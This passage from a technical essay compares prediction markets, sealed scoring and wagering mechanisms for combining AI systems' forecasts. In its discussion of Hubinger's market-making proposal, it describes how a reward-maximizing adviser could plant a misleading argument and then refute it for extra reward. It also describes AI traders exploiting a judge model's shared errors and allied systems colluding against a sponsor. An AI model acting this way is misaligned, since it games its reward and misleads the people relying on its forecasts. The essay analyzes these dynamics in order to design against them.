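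A trader might now hide evidence to influence the draw. Hossain and colleagues prove that if a trader holds m of the K pieces, hiding evidence changes the probabilities by at most m/(τK) in total. With 5 pieces out of 100 and τ = 1, the trader can shift a yes/no forecast by no more than 2.5 percentage points, so it gains little. But the draw then only slightly favors the better model. If one model answers 80 percent of the test questions correctly and its rival 60 percent, the better model wins only 55 percent of the time. With τ = 0.1 it wins 88 percent of the time, but the limit on the trader's influence rises to 25 percentage points.

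A sponsor can accept the random draw if it ignores the price and reads the test results directly, as the paper suggests. The market is then mainly a way to pay for that evidence.

The incentive result also assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not invent it, that no trader holds a large share of it, and that the quality score is accurate. The last assumption is hard to meet. One proposed score divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that pass, so a question that one model in ten answers correctly scores 9. A question with a wrong answer key could easily earn the same score. In the paper's design, a language model accepts or rejects each item. Anyone may stake money to challenge the decision with a counter-argument, and the same model then decides again. Hossain and colleagues concede that this model remains a central point of failure.

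### Panels of language models as judges

Language models are fast and cheap enough to settle thousands of questions, but their error rates are still high. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and tested them on 1,189 resolved questions from the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables.

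| Judge | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.11% |

The three judges mostly failed on the same questions, with error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. If the errors of three judges of this quality were independent, their majority vote would be about 91 percent accurate.

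Kota attributes the poor result after debate to persuasive wrong arguments, but the paper's counts suggest another cause. Reading the others' arguments changed 45 right answers to wrong and 43 wrong answers to right, a net loss of 2 out of more than 3,500. Those counts imply that the models in that run were right only about 76 percent of the time before they saw any arguments. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the experiment is weak evidence against debate.

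Agreement between the models is a more useful signal. The majority was right 57.8 percent of the time when the models split two to one. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, they were right 97.9 percent of the time, and these cases made up 47 percent of the questions. A sponsor could let the panel settle those questions and send the rest to a person. The sponsor should first check the threshold on new questions, because 0.91 was the median confidence in the data used to measure this accuracy.

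Stronger judges make fewer errors but still share them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than a single judge. Unanimous judges can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case.

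Clearer questions would help any judge, but language models seem poor at spotting unclear ones. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that models had limited success predicting from a question's wording whether traders would dispute it, although they judged disputed questions consistently.

### When the judge and a trader share a base model

A judge that makes the same mistakes as one of the traders is particularly dangerous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

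In a market, traders can profit from sharing the judge's errors. Suppose the true answer is no, the price of yes is 0.2, and the judge will wrongly rule yes. A trader built on the same base model as the judge makes the same mistake, moves the price to 0.9 and earns 150.4 dollars. A better-informed trader who then moves the price from 0.9 to 0.1 loses 219.7 dollars. Neither trader lied, but the settled record shows the first as the better forecaster. Over many questions, this pattern shifts money and influence to models related to the judge.

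The sponsor can choose a judge from a model family that no trader uses, and keep the judge's identity secret. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies still have a lot in common.

A more reliable method is possible if the sponsor can use a trustworthy but expensive judge. After trading closes, the sponsor picks a random tenth of the questions, has the judge settle them, multiplies the payments on them by ten and cancels all trades on the rest. As with the earlier random choice between car designs, traders expect the same profit as if the judge had settled every question, but deposits and worst-case losses are ten times larger. At b = 100, the sponsor could lose 693 dollars on one yes/no question that the judge settles.

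### Forecasting what a person will conclude

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made the judge's opinion the explicit target in his 2020 proposal "AI safety via market making". The method trains a model to answer hard questions, using two models and a person.

The first model, the predictor, states the probability that the person will answer yes. The second, the adviser, gives an argument. The predictor revises its probability, the adviser gives another argument, and so on. Finally, the person reads all the arguments and answers. Training rewards the predictor for forecasting that answer and the adviser for moving the forecast as far as possible in either direction. After training, the developer discards the adviser and uses the predictor.

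The predictor acts as the market maker and the adviser as a trader who can release news. If the forecast is 0.4 and the adviser knows an argument that will raise it to 0.7, the adviser could buy securities on yes at 40 cents and gain 30 cents on each. In the intended equilibrium, no such opportunity remains because the forecast already matches what the person would believe after hearing every argument and rebuttal.

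This requires an adviser that is myopic at each step, in the sense used earlier for single-trade training. Suppose the adviser has a sound argument that would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, for a reward of 0.4. An adviser that maximizes its total reward could instead use a misleading argument to lower the forecast to 0.1, then refute that argument to raise it to 0.9, earning 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. It could also release its information in small pieces to keep control of the process. Hubinger considers the myopia requirement an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan beyond one step may be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

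The main objection is that the equilibrium describes what a person will believe, which may be false. If a false argument convinces people more than any correct rebuttal, an accurate predictor forecasts the false conclusion. Hubinger accepts that this could happen. As a partial remedy, he lets the adviser question a saved copy of its earlier self in front of the person, so it can expose its own lies and earn a reward for the resulting change. This helps against lies that somebody can expose, but not against errors the person can't recognise even when shown them.

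Critics also doubt that training would reach the equilibrium. Once the predictor always gives the right answer, the adviser earns nothing, so it might do better to vary its arguments at random to keep the predictor uncertain. Hubinger replies that such an adviser isn't myopic in the sense he intends, because it considers how its habits shape the predictor.

### A test without the incentives

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this procedure on 16 models from three families. One copy of a model made a judgment and gave a probability. A second copy argued for whatever would change that probability most, and the first copy judged again. The exchange stopped after ten judgments, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first judgment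 to the last.

| Task | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The paper prints −1.0 for GPT models on the justice task, which is the average without GPT-4.1 nano.)

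The models behind these averages differed widely. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained an average of only 1. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models became less accurate on four of the five tasks. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow an argument but are still unsure enough to change their answers.

Even the clear gains don't show that the incentives work. The models didn't receive the rewards in Hubinger's proposal and weren't trained on them, so only a prompt told the second copy, the adviser, to move the probability. The first copy, the predictor, had no human conclusion to predict. Because both copies were the same model, the adviser knew nothing that the predictor didn't and had the same blind spots. The final judgment also came after several extra rounds of thought, which might have raised accuracy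 without any adviser.

Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith on both sides, so the study mostly measures whether a model improves its answers when a copy of itself criticises them. To test the incentives, researchers would have to train both models on their rewards and include questions on which the adviser knows a false argument that the judge finds convincing. They could then count how often the predictor settles on the falsehood.

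## When to use a market and when to score or wager instead

Instead of running a market, a sponsor with several AI systems could collect a sealed forecast from each and score it privately, let the systems bet against one another, or judge them by their profits on a public exchange. These alternatives avoid some of a market's problems, but sealed forecasts and one-off bets stop the systems from learning from each other.

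### Scoring each system in private

The simplest alternative pays every system as if it were the only forecaster. Each one sends the sponsor a sealed forecast and receives

b ln(its probability for the actual outcome / the sponsor's opening probability for that outcome).

If each system is scored separately and paid by how much its log score beats that of a fixed starting forecast, it earns what a lone trader in an LMSR would, so honest reporting is still best. No system sees another's forecast, so none can gain by waiting or bluffing.

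However, the sponsor may pay for the same information several times. The table compares three systems on a yes/no question with b = 100 and an opening probability of 0.5. As on the batch question, each system has a test result that is right 80 percent of the time.

| Sponsor's cost (dollars) | Three separate scores | One LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 207.9 | 69.3 |
| Average, if the tests err independently | 57.8 | 41.2 |
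| Average, if all three have the same test result | 57.8 | 19.3 |

The sponsor could match the market's worst-case loss by scoring each system at b = 33.3. But the database search that was worth 8.2 dollars at b = 100 would then be worth only 2.7 dollars.

The sponsor also has to combine the forecasts itself. Suppose two systems both report 0.5 on a question that opened at 0.25. If they read the same news story, the right combined forecast is 0.5. If each has a noisy reading of the outcome and their errors are independent, it is 0.75. On the launch question, if both parts are ready, it is 1. No fixed formula gives all three answers. Traders in a market can in principle work out which case applies, though the language models in Galanis's harder puzzles often couldn't.

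On the launch question, separate scoring costs an average of 43.2 dollars, compared with 56.2 for a market. The market costs more there because it also pays for combining the two facts.

Allied systems can exploit a sponsor that scores each of them separately. Suppose two of them believe 0.6 and 0.8. If both report 0.7, their combined payment at b = 100 rises by 2.1 dollars if the answer is yes and by 11.8 dollars if it is no, and the sponsor never learns that they disagreed. They can gain more by sharing evidence first. On the batch question, two systems that report separately expect 38.5 dollars between them, but 63.8 if they pool their test results and both report the joint belief. If both tests indicate a fault, each system reports 0.94, which already reflects both tests. A sponsor that treats the two reports as independent evidence will count the tests twice and arrive at 0.996. In an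 LMSR, allies trading one after another earn nothing extra from either strategy, because the intermediate prices cancel out of their combined payment.

Scoring each system separately makes it more expensive to push the combined forecast in a chosen direction. Under the quadratic rule with b = 100, one of three systems must misreport by 0.15 to shift a plain average by 0.05, which costs it an expected $4.50. Three allied systems can produce the same shift for a total of $1.50. In a quadratic market, the last trader can produce it alone for $0.50.

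*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a working example of sealed scoring. Before the deadline, each AI agent publishes a scrambled code computed from its forecasts and a secret random string. After the deadline, it reveals both, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. This prevents agents from copying a rival's forecasts or changing their own afterwards.

The benchmark compares each agent's squared error with that of the Polymarket price, so an agent that copies the price scores zero. A sponsor could pay agents for improving on a public price in the same way, and honesty would remain their best strategy.

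Past scores can help the sponsor choose weights, but only after many questions have settled. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 settled questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.02 in squared error. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A sponsor with fifty past questions therefore has little basis for anything more elaborate than averaging the forecasts of the systems it trusts.

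### Letting the systems bet against each other

In a wagering mechanism, each system submits a forecast and a wager, and the operator moves money from the less accurate systems to the more accurate ones. The standard version is the weighted-score mechanism. Let wᵢ be system i's wager and sᵢ its score under a strictly proper rule with limited range, such as the quadratic rule. Its profit is

wᵢ(sᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ).

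The profits add up to zero, so the sponsor pays nothing. Separating system i from the rest turns the formula into

[wᵢW / (wᵢ + W)] × (sᵢ − s̄),

where W is the others' total wager and s̄ is their wager-weighted average score. The system's forecast affects only sᵢ, so it does best by reporting honestly. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, cite a 2008 proof that no other deterministic mechanism combines honesty with four further properties. These include payments that add up to zero and no gain from splitting an account.

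The honesty result assumes that systems wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw the others' reports and wagers. Suppose a system knows that its rivals bet heavily when "yes" is likely. The multiplier in square brackets is then larger when the answer is yes, which distorts the system's incentive to report honestly. The Milgrom and Stokey argument against speculating also applies, since the sponsor pays no subsidy.

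The wagers are also a poor measure of how much a system knows. The multiplier grows with wᵢ, so a system should wager the maximum allowed if it expects to beat the others and nothing otherwise. A sponsor that used wagers as weights would learn only which systems expected to win.

### A wager that measures expected advantage

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a mechanism called WALLA to fix both problems. System i's profit is

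wᵢ(sᵢ − mᵢ − cwᵢ).

The baseline mᵢ depends only on the other systems' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive number that the sponsor chooses. The combined forecast is the average of all the forecasts, weighted by the wagers.

The proof of honesty takes one step. The system's expected profit is

wᵢ(E[sᵢ] − E[mᵢ]) − cwᵢ²,

where E means the average according to the system's own belief. Its forecast appears only in E[sᵢ], and a strictly proper score makes that largest when the forecast equals the belief. This holds whatever the other systems do, however the system formed its belief, and for any positive wager.

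A system with expected advantage A = E[sᵢ] − E[mᵢ] expects a profit of Aw − cw² from wagering w. The slope of this profit in w is A − 2cw, so the best wager is A/(2c), which has an expected profit of A²/(4c). If A is negative, the best wager is zero.

For example, suppose the score is quadratic, 1 − (error)², and c = 1/2. Model C estimates the chance of yes at 0.8 and predicts that all the others will report 0.6. Under that estimate, its expected score is 0.84 and each of theirs is 0.80, so it wagers 0.04. If its estimate were 0.9, it would wager 0.09.

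With this score, a system expects to beat a single rival by the squared gap between their forecasts. Two systems that knew each other's forecasts but kept their own would therefore wager equal amounts, and weighting the forecasts by wager would add nothing. Wagers become useful only when systems have learned which questions they tend to do well on.

The sponsor loses at most S²/(4c), where S is the range of possible scores, regardless of how many systems take part or how much they wager. However, the reward for information is small compared with this cap. Model C's expected profit is the cap multiplied by (A/S)², whatever the value of c. With a cap of 69.3 dollars, that is 11 cents. In an LMSR with the same cap, Model C's expected profit from moving the price from 0.6 to 0.8 is 9.2 dollars.

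Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. The first is the wager-weighted average of the rivals' scores, which allows a small riskless profit when the rivals disagree. If two rivals with equal wagers report 0.6 and 0.8, a third system that reports 0.7 beats their average score by 0.01 whatever happens. The second is the score of the rivals' average forecast. It removes the riskless profit, but a rival's improved forecast can then sometimes raise a system's own expected profit.

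The proof covers each system separately, so common ownership is still a problem. Suppose one operator owns both systems in a two-system pool and believes the probability is 0.8. It can have one system report 0 with a tiny wager and the other report 0.8. With the 69.3-dollar cap, it expects to earn 28.4 dollars, compared with nothing if both reported 0.8. Outsiders with larger wagers would dilute the effect of the bad forecast.

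### How well the wagers worked

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each to choose its wager based on the model's internal state. Each network learned from its own payouts, without its operator having to see a rival's forecast, because dividing the profit by the wager and adding cwᵢ gives the system's actual advantage.

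The table gives the percentage of questions that the combined forecast got right. The central method in the last column reads the internal states of all the models, which competing companies would be unlikely to allow.

| Test | Plain average | Best single model | WALLA | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions, four copies of one model, one of which sees the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 87.6 (with the abstract) | 87.0 | 87.8 |
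| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |

WALLA was good at identifying which copy of the model had read the abstract. With four different models, it did somewhat better than the best single model on medical exams and about as well on general knowledge.

The forecasting test used invented questions with known probabilities. One copy of a model saw evidence that often moved the right forecast closer to even odds, which made that copy look less confident than the others. Weighting by confidence did worse than a plain average. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest weight, and with four copies its combined forecast was off by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for the plain average. With twelve copies, WALLA's error rose to 24.0 points, probably because the small wagers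 from the eleven uninformed copies added up. The central method's error with twelve copies was 7.9 points.

These experiments don't test honesty. The researchers took each probability directly from the model's output layer, so no model could misreport. The operators' incentive to take part is also doubtful. On the general-knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, though for two of them the margin of error included zero. A model's own probabilities imply that it will profit on average, but those probabilities are wrong if the model is overconfident. When the researchers corrected one model's overconfidence, its average losses shrank.

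A more basic limitation is that each system reports once and never learns from the others. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the reports. If two systems on the batch question both report 0.8, WALLA returns 0.8, although the two tests together justify 0.94. On the launch question, it returns 0.5 when the product is certain to ship. Ideal traders in an LMSR would reach the right answer in both cases.

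### Why exchange profits are a poor test of forecasting

Kalshi and Polymarket use an order book, where traders post offers to buy or sell a certain number of securities at a stated price and the exchange matches them. A buyer may get hundreds of securities at almost the same price if enough people are selling, whereas in an LMSR the price rises throughout the purchase.

This difference separates profit from accuracy. Gu and colleagues consider a trader who buys as many securities as it would need to move a market maker's price to its forecast. They prove that its expected profit is

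score gap + disagreement − slippage.

The score gap is the forecast's expected score minus the price's. The disagreement term measures how far apart the forecast and the price are, and is never negative. With a cost-function market maker, slippage exactly cancels disagreement, so the trader's expected profit is the score gap alone. On a busy exchange, slippage may be close to zero, in which case traders also earn money just for disagreeing with the price.

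Take the earlier example, where the right probability is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and a model believes 0.9. At b = 100, the model buys 219.7 securities in the LMSR. The score gap is −29.1 dollars and the disagreement term is 51.1 dollars, so the model would gain 22.0 dollars despite its bad forecast if it could buy all the securities at 50 cents on an exchange. In the LMSR, slippage is also 51.1 dollars, which cancels the disagreement term and leaves the 29.1-dollar loss calculated earlier.

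Gu and colleagues found this pattern in 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated the trades, assuming that none of them moved the price. The table shows the results for four of the models with bets based on the logarithmic score, as a percentage of the money spent.

| Model | Score gap | Disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +7.5 | +20.9 | +28.4 |
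| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.7 | +12.6 | +23.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +8.6 | +12.9 | +21.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −9.5 | +21.2 | +11.7 |

Gemini had the highest return of the four but only the third-best score gap. The margins of error are wide, so these figures don't establish which of the top three is better. With bets based on the quadratic score, however, GPT-5.5 made a significant profit of 16.8 percent even though it was significantly less accurate than the market.

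Earnings also depend on the betting rule. Claude Fable 5 would have earned 26.8 percentage points less if it had put its money on the largest disagreements instead of using the quadratic bets. Gu and colleagues prove that bets derived from a proper score are essentially the only ones that guarantee an expected profit whenever the forecast outscores the price, provided slippage is small enough.

Real trading adds more noise. The same researchers gave Gemini 3 a 200-dollar account on Kalshi, and it made 80 percent in 26 days, but 24 percent without its three best and three worst trades. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same six models on Kalshi and Polymarket over the same four weeks. The models lost an average of 22.6 percent on Kalshi and 1.1 percent on Polymarket, where they could choose from many more questions and one model never traded.

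A model's share of winning bets was a poor guide to its profit. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4 percent of its settled positions but lost 1.85 percent of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5 percent and lost 0.09 percent.

A sponsor choosing forecasters should ask for probabilities and score them. An exchange is more useful as a source of free forecasts, since the price of a contract that outsiders trade heavily can serve as the opening price in the sponsor's own market.

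### Hiding individual trades

Every trade in an LMSR reveals the trader's new forecast if the trader is honest. A drug company whose model uses confidential trial results might stay out of the market to keep rivals from seeing the model's forecast.

The usual standard for hiding a trade is differential privacy. Take two trading histories, x and x′, that differ in one trade, and let M be the random process that produces the published prices. M is ε-differentially private if

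Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S]

for every set S of possible price sequences. With ε = 1, changing one trade can't make any pattern of prices more than 2.7 times as likely.

A market maker could try to hide trades by adding random noise to its count of securities before it quotes a price. But traders can profit from the noise. Suppose noise raises an LMSR price from 0.5 to 0.55 at b = 100. A trader who believes the probability is 0.5 can push the price back and expect to earn 50 cents. The market maker has to add fresh noise to hide this trade too, so the trader soon gets another chance to profit.

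Cummings and colleagues use this strategy to prove an impossibility result for noisy cost-function markets. After each trade that brings the price to the trader's target, privacy requires that new noise move it away again with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27 percent when ε = 1. Each such move lets the trader profit again by correcting the price, so the sponsor's loss is capped only if these probabilities have a finite sum over all trades. If e^ε grows in proportion to the number of trades, the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. So e^ε must grow faster than the number of trades, and the privacy guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. The proof assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the current trade and that the market maker charges no fees.

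Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, avoid the problem by charging a fee. Each trader may buy or sell at most one security and pays before the market maker draws the new noise. If the sponsor wants the published price to stay within α of the true one, a fee of α per trade covers the expected cost of the noise. The fee makes the price less precise, because a trader whose belief is within 2α of the price may have no reason to trade.

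The fee alone isn't enough, because the market must also be deep enough to hide each trade, and the required depth grows slowly with the number of traders. Frongillo and Waggoner therefore run a series of markets. Each is built for four times as many traders as the one before and opens at that market's final price. Only a limited number of traders can profit by correcting the price, so if a market fills up, its fees exceed its losses and pay for the next one. This caps the sponsor's expected loss at a fixed amount, however many people trade.

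That cap is very high for a small market. Suppose the sponsor wants ε = 1 and a 95 percent chance that the published price always stays within 5 cents of the true one. For a yes/no LMSR with securities that pay $1, the paper's formula gives a cap of about $90,500. The guarantee also covers only one trade at a time. If a system makes ten trades, the factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000. The design could suit a huge crowd of small traders but not a dozen AI systems.

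Firms that trust the sponsor can get privacy much more cheaply by submitting sealed forecasts that are scored separately. Cummings and colleagues point out that this hides each report from the other participants, though it gives up zero-sum payments and protection against one firm using several accounts. The sponsor should also be careful about publishing the combined forecast, because if it publishes a plain average of three reports, two allied firms can work out the third from their own.

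Wagering also has a private version, in which random payouts hide the forecasts but not the wagers. At ε = 1, it reduces expected profits to 63 percent of their usual size. With ten equal wagers, profits are guaranteed only a 95 percent chance of differing from their expected values by at most 59 percent of the wager. An operator would therefore need many questions to tell good forecasting from luck.

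### Choosing a mechanism

An LMSR is the best choice when the systems hold different pieces of evidence and can learn from one another's trades. It also suits a sponsor with a fixed budget and an uncertain number of entrants, since extra systems don't raise the maximum loss. The sponsor should use planted puzzles to check that the systems do learn from prices, because otherwise the market loses its main advantage over scoring each system separately.

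Separate scoring makes more sense for two or three systems with different owners, especially if they need privacy or would try to exploit a second turn. The sponsor needs enough money to pay each one and a good idea of how their evidence overlaps. Copies of one model are poor candidates, because the sponsor would pay for each copy and learn little from the extra ones.

WALLA suits a long series of similar questions on which a different system is the expert each time, such as medical questions that call for different specialties. The main task in such a series is to identify the expert for each question. WALLA is a poor choice when the answer depends on combining facts, or when operators need a substantial payment to do research.

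The sponsor can still combine evidence from systems that report separately by giving all their sealed forecasts and reasons to another AI system that submitted none, then scoring that system's final forecast. The reporting systems have no later turn to exploit, and the last system can judge whether two reports rest on the same news story. Debate also lets systems share evidence, and it did slightly better than a market of mostly honest copies in the experiment by Begin and colleagues, but those agents earned nothing for being right. With three reporting systems and b = 100, adding a paid combiner raises the sponsor's maximum cost to 277 dollars, four times that of one LMSR. That may be worth paying on a question like the launch, where a plain average would miss the answer.
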